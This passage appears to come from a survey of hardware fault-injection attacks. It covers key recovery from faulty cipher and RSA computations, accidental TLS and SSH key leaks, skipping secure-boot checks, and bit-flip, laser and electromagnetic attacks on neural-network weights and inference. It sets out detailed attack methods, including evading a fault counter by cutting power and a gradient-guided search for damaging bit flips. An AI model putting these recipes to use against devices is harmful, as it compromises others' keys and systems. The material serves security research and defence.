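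One wrong S-box entry is enough to reveal the key, however, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2018. Suppose a fault in the invented S-box changes the output for input 2 from 6 to 7. The S-box now never returns 6 and returns 7 for two different inputs. After the XOR with the key, 3, the chip never outputs 6 ⊕ 3 = 5, and it outputs 7 ⊕ 3 = 4 twice as often as any other value. An attacker who collects enough ciphertexts notices that 5 is missing and calculates the key as 5 ⊕ 6 = 3.

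This attack needs no plaintexts and no correct ciphertexts for comparison. In AES each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs a couple of thousand ciphertexts to be confident that one value is missing. An attacker who doesn't know which output disappeared from the table must consider 256 possibilities, each of which gives one complete candidate for the last round key.

### Learning only whether a fault had an effect

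All the attacks so far require the attacker to obtain wrong results, so a designer might make the device check each result and withhold it if it is wrong. The attacker can still tell whether the device gave a normal answer, and several attacks require only that information.

Biham and Shamir (1996), in *The next Stage of Differential Fault Analysis*, described an early attack on a cipher whose design is secret. The attack only checks whether outputs are equal. It assumes that the key is stored in memory where a disturbance can turn a 1 into a 0 but not the reverse, and that the device also accepts new keys from the user.

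For example, if a device holds the key 1010, the attacker encrypts a fixed plaintext, gently disturbs the memory with the power off, encrypts the same plaintext again, and repeats the process. The ciphertext changes whenever a key bit drops to 0. If the key goes from 1010 to 1000 and then to 0000, the attacker sees three different ciphertexts and knows only that the last belongs to 0000. The attacker then loads 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 into the device until one of them, 1000, produces the second ciphertext. Next, the attacker tries adding a second 1 in each possible place until the resulting key, 1010, produces the first ciphertext. For a 128-bit key, the search takes at most about 8,000 encryptions. Biham and Shamir did not test the attack on a device.

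Anderson and Kuhn gave an even simpler example in 1997. DES keys contain check bits, and a proper implementation returns an error if these don't match the key. The attacker uses two fine needles to set one bit of the stored key to 1. If the device still works, the bit was already 1. If it reports a key error, the bit was 0, and the attacker changes it back before testing the next one.

*Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) applied the idea to temporary faults, in what cryptographers now call a safe-error attack. Many safe-error attacks exploit a protection against timing measurements. An RSA device that multiplies only where the digit of d is 1 takes longer for some keys than for others. To hide this, designers make the device multiply at every digit and discard the result where the digit is 0.

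The attacker disturbs one multiplication at a time. If the signature is still correct, the device must have thrown that result away, so the digit is 0. In the RSA example, d is 103, or 1100111 in binary. If the device computes the signature directly and the attacker disturbs each of the seven multiplications in turn, the signature will be correct twice and wrong or missing five times. The attacker has to know when each multiplication happens, but needn't know the message or see the signature. Researchers have since used the same kind of yes-or-no signal to read out neural networks' weights.

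### Faults that change nothing

A safe-error attack disturbs a value that the device may not use. In 2007, Clavier's *Secret External Encodings Do not Prevent Transient Fault Analysis* showed that a fault in a value the device does use can reveal just as much. The attack assumes a fault that forces the result of an XOR to 0. If the encryption's output stays the same, the XOR result was probably 0 even without the fault. When the XOR combines a known byte with a key byte, a result of 0 means that the two bytes are equal.

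Clavier attacked a harder target, a cipher that wraps DES in two secret transformations, one before it and one after, so that the attacker knows neither the input nor the output of DES itself. This is one possible design for pay-TV and mobile phone ciphers, whose specifications are often secret. He combined two observations on the same input. If forcing a data byte to 0 near the end of one round has no effect, that byte was already 0. If forcing the result of the XOR with the key to 0 in the next round also has no effect, the S-box receives either zeros or another input with the same output. Each output of a DES S-box can come from four different inputs, and one of the six data bits comes from a neighbouring byte that the attacker doesn't know. This leaves 4 × 2 = 8 of the 64 possible values for that part of the key.

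The method needs many faults. In Clavier's simulations, 50,000 faults typically left about 16,000 possible keys, and 100,000 left about 100. The method also depends on an 8-bit processor, because a 16-bit result is 0 by chance only once in 65,536 times. Clavier reports, though, that he found real chips with this kind of fault and attacked them.

Forcing a value to 0 reliably is difficult. *SIFA* (Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues, 2018) presents the statistical ineffective fault attack, which doesn't require it. The attack works with almost any fault that changes some values more often than others, and the attacker doesn't have to know which values.

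Consider a two-bit value inside a cipher, and a fault that turns each 1 into a 0 half the time. The chip encrypts everything twice and releases the ciphertext only if both results agree. The attacker disturbs one of the two encryptions, and so receives a ciphertext only when the fault changed nothing:

| Value before the fault | Chance that it stays the same | Share among released ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|
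| 00 | 1 | 44% |
| 01 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 11 | 1/4 | 11% |

Without the fault, each value would make up 25%. Every released ciphertext is correct, but together they form a biased sample because the protection filters the output.

To get the key, the attacker guesses part of the last round key and decrypts each ciphertext back to the disturbed value. With a wrong guess, the results look almost evenly spread. With the right one, the bias appears. Dobraunig and colleagues measure it by adding up the squared differences from an even spread:

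SEI = Σ (p(x) − 1/N)²

SEI stands for squared Euclidean imbalance, p(x) is the share of value x, and N is the number of possible values. Here the right guess gives an SEI of about 0.059, and an even spread would give 0. For AES, the attacker guesses four key bytes together, tries about four billion combinations, and keeps the one with the highest SEI.

The attack fails if the fault never leaves a value unchanged, or if it leaves all values unchanged equally often. A perfect bit flip meets the first condition, but real flips are often more likely in one direction. If a 1 flips 75% of the time and a 0 only 50%, the released ciphertexts have the same bias as in the table. Failed injections weaken the bias but don't remove it, so the attacker only needs more ciphertexts.

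Dobraunig and colleagues used plain clock glitches to attack two software versions and one hardware version of AES, all of which encrypted twice and compared the results. They also broke a protection that returns a useless ciphertext after a fault. Azouaoui, Papagiannopoulos and Zürner later showed in *Blind Side-Channel SIFA* that a similar attack can use side-channel measurements instead of the ciphertexts.

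### Skipping a check

Some attackers don't need the key, because the check that depends on it ends in a single yes-or-no decision. In a simple form of secure boot, the processor verifies the maker's signature on the software and puts "valid" or "invalid" in a register. A jump instruction then stops the start-up if the register contains "invalid". If a fault makes the processor skip the jump, it continues with the next instruction and starts the attacker's software, even though the maker's signing key remains secret.

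The effect of skipping a jump depends on how the programmer arranged the code. If the processor jumps to the start-up routine when the signature is valid and otherwise continues to a halt instruction, skipping the jump only halts the device. The attacker would have to corrupt the comparison or the stored result instead. A PIN check works the same way and has the same weakness.

The attacker must find the right moment, but can see at once whether an attempt worked, since the device either starts or doesn't. The usual defence against repeated attempts is a counter that locks the device. Dobraunig and colleagues explain that an attacker can get round a simple counter of detected faults by watching the chip's power consumption, which shows when the new count is being written to memory, and cutting the power before the write finishes.

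Skipping a check can also expose the key indirectly. Chip makers build in a test routine that can read the memory, then blow a fuse to disable the routine after testing. Anderson and Kuhn describe an attacker who bridged the blown fuse with two needles and used the test routine to read the card's contents.

The methods make quite different demands:

| Attack | The attacker must know | The attacker must inject | The attacker must observe |
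|---|---|---|---|
| RSA in two halves | The public key and the exact number signed | Any error in one half only | One faulty signature |
| DFA | The cipher | A small error or a skipped instruction, usually in the last rounds | Correct and faulty ciphertexts of the same plaintext |
| Changed S-box | The cipher | One wrong table entry | Many ciphertexts |
| One-directional faults in a stored key | Nothing about the cipher, but how to load new keys | Changes from 1 to 0 | Whether two ciphertexts are equal |
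| Safe error | When each step takes place | An error in a step whose result the device may discard | Whether the answer is correct |
| Clavier's attack | When each instruction runs | A result forced to 0, thousands of times | Whether the output changes |
| SIFA | The cipher | Many faults that affect some values more than others | The correct ciphertexts among the results |
| Skipped check | When the check takes place | A skipped or altered instruction | Whether the device accepts |

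### Accidental faults in web servers

The one-signature attack on RSA requires so little of the attacker that it also works on accidental faults. Web servers use RSA keys in TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. In a common variant, the server signs a new message at the start of each connection to prove its identity. Before TLS 1.3, the signature used the older padding, which has no random content, and the visitor knew everything the server had signed.

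For *Factoring RSA Keys With TLS Perfect Forward Secrecy*, Weimer (2015) wrote a program that connected to servers across the internet and tried Lenstra's calculation whenever a connection failed. Over nine months and about 4.8 billion connections of the relevant type, it recovered 272 private keys. Most belonged to network equipment rather than well-known websites. Devices made by Hillstone Networks accounted for 235 of the keys.

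The causes of the leaks varied. Hillstone and two other makers confirmed that they used hardware from Cavium. Cavium had also given Hillstone and ZyXEL a modified version of OpenSSL, and both stopped the leak by turning off hardware acceleration, which restored OpenSSL's own check of each signature. One device by another maker leaked its key in every signature, apparently because part of the stored key was corrupt. Two Fortinet devices leaked their keys once each, in over 90 million connections to similar devices.

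Errors like these can go unnoticed for years, because most of the browsers Weimer tested silently retried after a bad signature. The number of affected devices was probably higher than he could measure, because his program made only a tiny fraction of the world's connections and could not reach equipment on private networks.

Weimer had to connect to each server himself. Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues showed in *Open to a fault* (2022) that an eavesdropper can recover keys without sending anything. They recorded the opening messages of connections at two American universities, which included 2.7 billion server signatures. Nearly 2,000 signatures were invalid, and some revealed three private keys belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu. Those keys had protected more than a million connections in the data. New and archived scans from 2015 to 2022 yielded another 127 keys.

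These faults were accidental. No one controlled when or where they occurred, and they affected only a very small share of signatures. They still exposed keys because an eavesdropper can observe billions of signatures and needs only one with a suitable error. TLS 1.3 prevents this attack by encrypting the signature and adding random padding.

Engineers had thought that SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, was safe from eavesdroppers because its signatures cover a secret known only to the two ends of the connection. In *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices*, Ryan, He and colleagues (2023) found a way to recover the signing key from a faulty signature without that secret, and used it to find hundreds of exposed keys.

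## Changing the stored weights of a neural network

In a cipher, one wrong bit in an early round normally scrambles the whole output. Most wrong bits in a neural network's weights have no visible effect, because each weight contributes only one product to a large sum. In one experiment, random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by less than 5%. An attacker therefore has to find the few bits that matter, or cause so many errors that some of them hit those bits by chance.

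### What each bit is worth

The 8-bit signed integers that usually hold quantised weights have a format called two's complement:

q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

Setting the top bit of 5 gives −123, as in the table of fault models. The top bit of −5 (11111011) is already 1, so a bit-set fault leaves the number unchanged, while a bit flip would turn it into 123. Changing the last bit moves either number by only 1.

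The program multiplies these integers by a scale factor. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and the program stores it as 127, each step represents about 0.004. The stored 5 then represents about 0.02, and −123 represents about −0.48. The faulty weight has the wrong sign and about 25 times the correct magnitude, but it is still no larger in magnitude than the layer's largest weight. As long as the scale factor is correct, a fault cannot push an integer weight much further than that. 4-bit integers are similarly limited, to a range of −8 to 7, but two of them share a byte, so one damaged byte can corrupt two weights.

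Floating-point numbers have no such limit. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a number e, and 23 bits for the digits m after the point:

value = (−1)ˢ × 1.m × 2^(e − 127)

The number 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so e is 122, or 01111010 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 128. If it flips, e becomes 250 and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Few of the other bits can do much harm:

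| Bit that flips in 0.05 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.05 |
| Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Second exponent bit | Almost 0 |
| Sixth exponent bit | 0.8 |
| First bit after the point | About 0.034 |
| Last bit after the point | A change in the ninth decimal place |

A 16-bit floating-point number has only five exponent bits, and its exponent is e − 15 instead of e − 127. For 0.05, e is 10, and flipping the top exponent bit raises it to 26, which changes the number to 1.6 × 2¹¹, or about 3,280. That is far less than 10³⁷ but still far larger than ordinary weights, most of which lie between −1 and 1.

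Nearly every floating-point weight lies between −2 and 2, where the top exponent bit is 0, so a fault that sets this bit to 1 can change almost any weight. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the other exponent bits are all 1, and setting the top bit produces the pattern reserved for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

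### One flip in a floating-point network

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, simulated single bit flips in 19 image classifiers to find out how many weights are vulnerable. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the eight smallest networks, which recognise handwritten digits, they tried every bit of every weight. The same test would have taken about 942 days on the largest network, so for the largest ones they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit.

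In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Each of the 19 had at least one weight in which a single bit flip destroyed more than 90% of the network's accuracy. Hong and colleagues compared flip directions in five of the networks, where all the harmful flips changed a 0 to a 1.

The share is close to half because most of the networks used the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, like the function in the invented controller. If a positive weight becomes enormous, the neuron's activation also becomes enormous and outweighs all the others. If a negative weight becomes enormous, the neuron's sum is usually negative, so ReLU turns it into zero and the error goes no further. Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by training one network with a function that lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable.

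An attacker who cannot choose which bit to flip is less likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimate that flipping one random bit in the weights of VGG16, a large image classifier, does serious damage about 1.3% of the time, because only one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit and only 42% of the weights are vulnerable to a flip in that bit. They call this estimate conservative.

A single bit flip can also make a network misclassify a specific input. In one of the digit networks, Hong and colleagues found 141 weights in which a flip made the network misread a particular 4 as a 6 while lowering its overall accuracy by less than 5%. Such weights were rarer than those in which a flip ruined the network.

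In the digit networks, quantisation, which stores the weights as integers, reduced the vulnerable share from about 50% to between 1% and 2%. One flip is then seldom enough, so an attacker usually needs a combination of flips.

### The bit-flip attack

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) developed a method for finding such combinations in quantised networks. The loss measures how bad a network's answers are, and the gradient describes how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. The attack raises the loss using the same kind of gradients that training uses to lower it.

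The gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight multiplied by what the bit is worth. Suppose a weight is stored as 5, or 00000101, and raising it by 1 would lower the loss by 0.01. The gradient for the weight is then −0.01, and some of its bits look like this:

| The bit is worth | Its value now | Gradient for the bit | Predicted change in the loss if it flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 0 | +1.28 | +1.28 |
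| 64 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The top bit is the best candidate by a wide margin. The bit worth 64 also has a large gradient, but flipping it would help the network. The predictions are rough, because a gradient describes small changes and a jump from 5 to −123 is a large one. The attack therefore uses gradients only to choose candidates, and then tries them out:

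1. Run the network on a small batch of inputs and calculate the gradient of the loss for every bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, whatever its sign. If a flip should raise the loss, flip the bit, measure the actual loss and flip it back.
3. Compare the layers and make the most damaging of these flips permanent.
4. Start again with the damaged network, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

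Each round needs only one trial per layer, about 20 for a 20-layer network, instead of one for each of its millions of bits. The attack recalculates the gradients in every round because a flip changes which bit would do the most damage next.

Rakin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights, or 93 million bits at 8 bits each. It sorts photographs from a collection called ImageNet into 1,000 classes, so guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Quantisation had lowered its accuracy only from 69.8% to 69.5%. Flipping 13 bits chosen by the method reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

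That count of 13 is the median of five trials with different batches of images. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each needed 11 flips, and AlexNet, an older design with nearly half a billion bits, needed 17. On smaller networks that sort pictures into ten classes, the count ranged from 6 to 31 at 8 bits per weight. Reducing the weights to 6 or 4 bits made no consistent difference. Quantisation thus protects a network well against single random flips but little against a search like this one.

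Rakin and colleagues think so few flips suffice because later layers amplify an error from an early one. In VGG16, 20 flips confined to the first layer reduced accuracy on the ten-class pictures to 10%, no better than guessing, while 20 flips confined to the last layer left it at 85%. They admit this explanation may be too simple, since in the ResNets the search spread its flips fairly evenly over the layers.

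The paper also reports that one random flip in the top exponent bit is enough to make a floating-point ResNet-18 malfunction completely, but the effect is less certain than this suggests. Hong and colleagues found that, in the related ResNet-50, such a flip reduced accuracy by at least 10% for only 48% of the weights they sampled.

The basic attack makes a network useless but does not control which wrong answers it gives. Other researchers have adapted the search to produce a particular wrong answer or to plant a backdoor.

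### What the attacker needs to know

For the search, the attacker needs the exact weights to calculate gradients, and a batch of typical inputs (128 or 256 images in these experiments). The attacker does not need the training data or the correct labels, and can use the undamaged network's predictions as labels instead. Rakin and colleagues also assume that the attacker can change exactly the chosen bits, in either direction.

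An attacker can easily learn a network's weights if the developer has published them. This can be feasible for private networks too, because many companies start from a public network, keep its early layers and train only the rest for their own task. Hong and colleagues imitated this by copying the first ten layers of public networks unchanged into new networks for traffic signs and flowers. Every weight that was vulnerable in the copied layers was also vulnerable in the new networks. An attacker could therefore search the public network for vulnerable weights and use the results against the private one.

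An attacker does not need to know the weights of a floating-point network to damage it. An attacker who can target the top exponent bit of any weight has a 40% to 50% chance of doing noticeable damage.

### Laser faults in weights read from Flash

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) reported the first physical version of the bit-flip attack on a microcontroller in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*. They acted as security testers who know the network completely and can open the chip. Their target, a common 32-bit microcontroller called the ARM Cortex-M3 with 128 kilobytes of Flash, ran small networks with 8-bit weights.

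The laser set bits while the processor was reading weights from Flash, as Colombier and colleagues had done with instructions. Such faults are transient, so the attacker had to repeat them at every inference.

The memory layout limited which weights the laser could affect together. Each 32-bit word of Flash held four weights, and bits at the same position in every word shared one line of wiring. Dumont and colleagues could aim the laser at the line for the top bit of the first weight in each word, which let them set the top bit of the first, fifth and ninth weights and so on. A single laser spot could therefore reach at most a quarter of the weights during one inference.

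They began with a network of four hidden neurons that identified three species of iris from flower measurements with 96% accuracy. At each laser position, they fired the laser every time the hidden layer loaded a weight, and tested the network on 50 samples. When the laser was over the most significant bits, accuracy dropped to about 30%, roughly what guessing would give. At the most damaging position, 40 shots caused this drop by changing only five bits from 0 to 1, because most of the weights were out of the laser's reach and some of the bits within reach were already 1.

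The second network recognized handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. It had 620 weights, or 4,960 bits. Dumont and colleagues again fired at every weight, and the largest drop in accuracy, 65.5%, came from 25 bit-sets. At a few positions, the faults slightly improved the network.

Trying every weight and position would take too long on a larger network, so Dumont and colleagues adapted the search by Rakin and colleagues to what the laser could do. The search ranks the bits by gradient, then removes those that are already 1 or that the laser cannot reach from its current position. It sets the highest-ranked remaining bit, recalculates the ranking, and repeats until it has set 20 bits. Dumont and colleagues ran this search in simulation for each position and chose the most damaging one, which was over the top bits of the second weight in each word. They then fired the laser only when the processor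 loaded the selected weights.

Five bit-sets reduced the network's accuracy from 92% to 39%. Ten reduced it to 25%, still above the 10% expected from guessing, and the remaining ten had no further effect. The measurements closely matched the simulation, but the laser did slightly more harm than predicted, possibly because its spot also affected neighbouring cells.

These results are for tiny networks, but Dumont and colleagues argue that network size is not the main obstacle, because the search already works on networks with millions of weights. On a more complex microcontroller, the harder task is working out how the Flash is organised, so that the attacker knows where to aim.

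### Electromagnetic pulses and non-volatile memory

An electromagnetic pulse can leave errors in the memory itself, unlike the laser shots in these experiments. Goswami and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a board that ran small neural networks with weights stored in ferroelectric memory (FRAM). Like Flash, FRAM keeps its contents without power, but it is much faster to write. Reading an FRAM cell normally erases it, so the chip has to write the value back each time. A disturbance during reading may therefore leave a lasting error.

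Breier and colleagues summarise the experiment, which used 8-bit versions of three families of image classifier, MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet, to sort pictures into ten classes. Pulses applied while the weights were loading corrupted the stored values, and lightweight networks lost up to 40% of their accuracy. Larger networks lost less, presumably because they had more redundant weights. *Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, a doctoral thesis that describes what appears to be the same work, adds that the damage came from pulses over specific parts of the chip. Neither summary gives the number of wrong bits, so the result is hard to compare with the laser experiments.

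Researchers have only recently begun to study FRAM as a target for attacks. *Be Write Back* (Huber and Schink, 2025) reports that earlier work on corrupted FRAM was mainly about safety.

### Four number formats under the same pulse

Simulations had suggested that floating-point weights are more fragile than integer weights, but nobody had compared the formats under the same physical fault until Breier and colleagues did so in February 2026. They stored each of four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in 32-bit floating point, 16-bit floating point, 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers.

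The target was a separate 4-megabyte SRAM chip. Most of the networks were too large for it, so the researchers split the weights into chunks that fit. They loaded a chunk into the chip, applied one electromagnetic pulse and read the contents back. They then put the damaged chunk into an otherwise intact network and measured its accuracy on 4,096 ImageNet photographs, using an ordinary graphics processor. In all, they tested 352 damaged networks.

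On average, a single pulse changed between 6% and 7.5% of the bits in a chunk, depending on the format, which is more than two million bits. The pulse overwrote whole rows of bytes with the same value, in a pattern that stayed the same after restarts and on different days.

All three ResNets collapsed to the level of guessing in both floating-point formats, whichever chunk the pulse had damaged. The integer versions sometimes did better, depending on the part of the network. The table gives the share of photographs for which the network's first choice was correct:

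| Network and format | No fault | Fault in the first layers | Fault in the middle | Fault in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
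| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

8-bit VGG-11 keeps an accuracy of around 70%, the figure highlighted in the paper's abstract, only when the faults hit the middle of the network, where one layer takes up about 98 of the network's roughly 130 megabytes. A single pulse changes about 0.6% of the weights in that layer, which has many more weights than it needs. The first layers together fit into one chunk, and a pulse there destroys the network's accuracy in every format. ResNet-18 takes up only three chunks at 8 bits, and no part of it could withstand a pulse.

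As expected from the arithmetic, the floating-point networks failed because some weights became NaN and others became enormous. In a typical chunk of 32-bit weights, 1.3%, or about 13,000, became NaN. In one chunk of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and to about ±3.4 × 10³⁸, the limit of the format, afterwards.

Breier and colleagues attribute the integers' better results to their limited range, but part of their explanation looks mistaken. They write that a byte of eight 1s gives an integer weight its maximum value. In two's complement, the format their paper describes, this byte is −1, and 11111110, the value that filled whole rows, is −2. The pulse thus replaced many integer weights with numbers close to zero, which does a network little harm. Four 11111110 bytes in a row make a 32-bit floating-point number of about −1.7 × 10³⁸. Integers may therefore have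 done well partly because the faults in this chip happened to leave them near zero. A pulse that left the byte 10000000, or −128, might have done them far more damage.

The set-up also simplified the attacker's task. The memory chip had no error correction and stored the data in simple order, and the network ran on a different machine. Breier and colleagues chose this set-up to isolate the effect of the number format, and they left tests on a complete device to future work.

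### Why simulations and experiments give different counts

The numbers of wrong bits in these studies differ by a factor of several hundred thousand:

| Study | 8-bit network | Wrong bits | Share of all weight bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, chosen flips, simulated | ResNet-18 | 13 | 0.00001% | From 69.5% to 0.1% |
| Rakin and colleagues, random flips, simulated | ResNet-18 | 100 | 0.0001% | Down by less than 1 point |
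| Dumont and colleagues, chosen bit-sets, laser | Digit network | 5 | 0.1% | From 92% to 39% |
| Breier and colleagues, one pulse, middle layers | VGG-11 | About 2.5 million | 0.2% | From 68.2% to 68.1% |
| Breier and colleagues, one pulse, first layers | VGG-11 | About 2.5 million | 0.2% | From 68.2% to 0.15% |

Thirteen well-chosen wrong bits in ResNet-18 do more harm than two million in the middle of VGG-11. Much of this difference arises because the simulated search can pick any of 93 million bits, while the pulse damages whatever lies under the coil.

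Real faults also tend to flip bits in only one direction. A laser that can only set bits to 1 cannot change the top bit of a negative integer, which is already 1, and this rules out a large share of the most valuable targets. Memory has similar restrictions, so the search in *DeepHammer* (2020), a Rowhammer attack, checks each candidate bit against a map of the memory's weak cells and moves on to the next-best bit if no cell can flip in the required direction. The substitutes do less damage, so the attacker needs to flip more bits.

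Fault counts from simulations and experiments don't always refer to the same thing either. The 13 simulated flips stay in memory and affect every later photograph, whereas the laser's five bit-sets last for one inference, so disturbing 100 inferences takes at least 500 successful shots. A single electromagnetic injection, by contrast, causes millions of errors.

The results also depend on when the attack stops. Rakin and colleagues continued until the network did no better than random guessing. Dumont and colleagues set a limit of 20 faults, arguing that requiring random guessing exaggerates the number of faults an attacker needs and makes it vary from trial to trial, because the last few bit flips only degrade a network that is already useless.

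Simulations can still be reliable. When Dumont and colleagues gave the simulation the same restrictions as their laser, it predicted the accuracy almost exactly. If a simulation can flip any bit, its fault count is better read as a lower limit on the number a real attacker would need. How many more the attacker would need depends on the memory and the injection method.

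## Disturbing the computation instead of the weights

An attacker can also make a network give a wrong answer without changing the weights in memory, by disturbing the chip as it multiplies, adds or compares. The next inference runs normally. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction*, point out that this suits an insider who wants to avoid detection. The glitch leaves no evidence on the device, such as weights that no longer match their recorded checksum.

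An attacker who disturbs the computation instead of the weights has to time the fault correctly and repeat it for every answer that should be wrong. In most of the microcontroller experiments, the researchers made the timing easier by having the program send a signal just before the step they wanted to disturb.

### Activation functions

*DeepLaser* reports the first such attack on real hardware. The researchers attacked an 8-bit microcontroller on an Arduino board, which ran a randomly generated network with 12 hidden neurons. They fired one laser pulse per activation function, moved the pulse step by step through the function's instructions, and noted which skipped instructions changed the network's answer.

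For ReLU, the program stores a positive sum as the neuron's activation and then jumps over the lines that set the activation to zero. If a fault makes the processor skip the jump, those lines run and overwrite the stored value with zero. In the invented controller from the first section, this fault in neuron A lowers the score for "stop" from 2 to 0, so the controller chooses "go", which scores 1.

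Another common activation function, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The laser made the processor skip the instruction that changes x to −x. The sigmoid function then returns 1 − σ(x) instead of σ(x), so for x = 2 it gives 0.12 instead of 0.88. The same skip in the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1, reverses the sign of the result.

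A fault in one hidden neuron seldom changes a trained network's answer. *DeepLaser* simulated faults in networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 15 to 80 neurons in the last hidden layer. Changing more than half of the answers required faults in at least half of those neurons if they used the sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, and in at least three quarters if they used ReLU. In a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 to 60 well-timed faults during one inference.

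### Loops and biases

An attacker can do more damage with one fault by disturbing code that controls many neurons. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues tried this in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023), using electromagnetic pulses and a laser on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller. Their network had about 71,000 parameters and sorted small pictures of clothing into ten classes. Without faults, it correctly classified 77 of the 100 pictures they used for the attacks.

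The network's first layer is convolutional, meaning it slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. The program works through the 32 filters in a loop, jumping back to the beginning at the end of each round. If the processor skips that jump, it leaves the loop and the remaining filters never run. Anderson and Kuhn's proposal to cut DES short relied on a similar fault.

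The damage depended on how early the loop ended. In the simulations, accuracy stayed between 75% and 82% when the loop ended at the 17th filter or later, so almost half of this network's filters contributed little to its accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the loop ended earlier. The electromagnetic pulses gave nearly the same results as the simulations, apart from crashes at two of the filters. Gaine and colleagues disturbed only the first filter with the laser, which reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

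When the loop ended at one of the first filters, the network often repeated its previous answer. The skipped filters write nothing to memory, so the later layers process the feature maps left over from the previous picture. Gaine and colleagues give the example of an intruder who steps up to an identification device just after an authorised person and, by causing the fault at the right moment, could be accepted as that person. The fault makes the inference unusually short, which a device could detect, and clearing the memory between inferences would prevent the effect.

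The researchers also attacked the biases in a later layer of 24 neurons. In the simulation and with the laser, the fault made the program store a memory address in place of the bias. Since an address is a much larger number, it dominates the neuron's sum. The electromagnetic pulses produced other wrong values. One such fault in one neuron had these effects on accuracy:

| Neuron with the wrong bias | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
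|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| First | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Second | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Third | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Fourth | 28% | 28% | 35% |

The results for the other 20 neurons were similar. Faults in each neuron also tended to produce particular wrong answers. With a fault in the first neuron, the network labelled about 50 of the 100 pictures "T-shirt". That falls some way short of Gaine and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can easily force a prediction by choosing which neuron to fault.

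Faults in the same layer's ReLU did less harm. When the researchers used a laser to skip the step that replaces negative sums with zero, accuracy fell only to 74%. Electromagnetic pulses lowered it to 61%, apparently because they also set some positive activations to zero. The simulation had not predicted that. The pulses also caused many freezes and restarts, more than the laser did, while the researchers were looking for a sensitive spot on the chip.

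### The final softmax

Many classifiers end with a function called softmax, which converts the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The program computes the exponentials in a loop, one class at a time, and adds them up for the denominator. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 1, 2 and 3, and a fault ends the loop after the first class:

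| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.09 |
| Correct probability | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Exponential after the fault | 2.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability after the fault | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first class now gets a probability of 1, even though it had the lowest score. The same would happen with any other scores, because the first exponential is always positive and the program divides it by itself, while the other classes keep the zeros stored for them before the loop began. Every input is therefore assigned to the first class, and which class comes first depends on how the developer numbered them.

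Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, carried out this attack with a clock glitch on an 8-bit microcontroller. The *DeepLaser* researchers had failed at softmax, getting either no output or invalid values. Fukuda and colleagues also timed the glitch without a signal from the program. They recorded the chip's power consumption in advance, picked out a characteristic pattern, and triggered the glitch whenever that pattern recurred. This makes the attack more realistic than most, since a finished product is unlikely to include a timing signal.

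Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, repeated the attack on a Cortex-M4 with digits and photographs, and report a high probability of misclassification. They also attacked networks that answer a yes-or-no question with a single sigmoid output. If the processor skips negating the sigmoid's input, a 90% probability of "yes" becomes 10%, so one fault in the last neuron is enough to reverse the answer.

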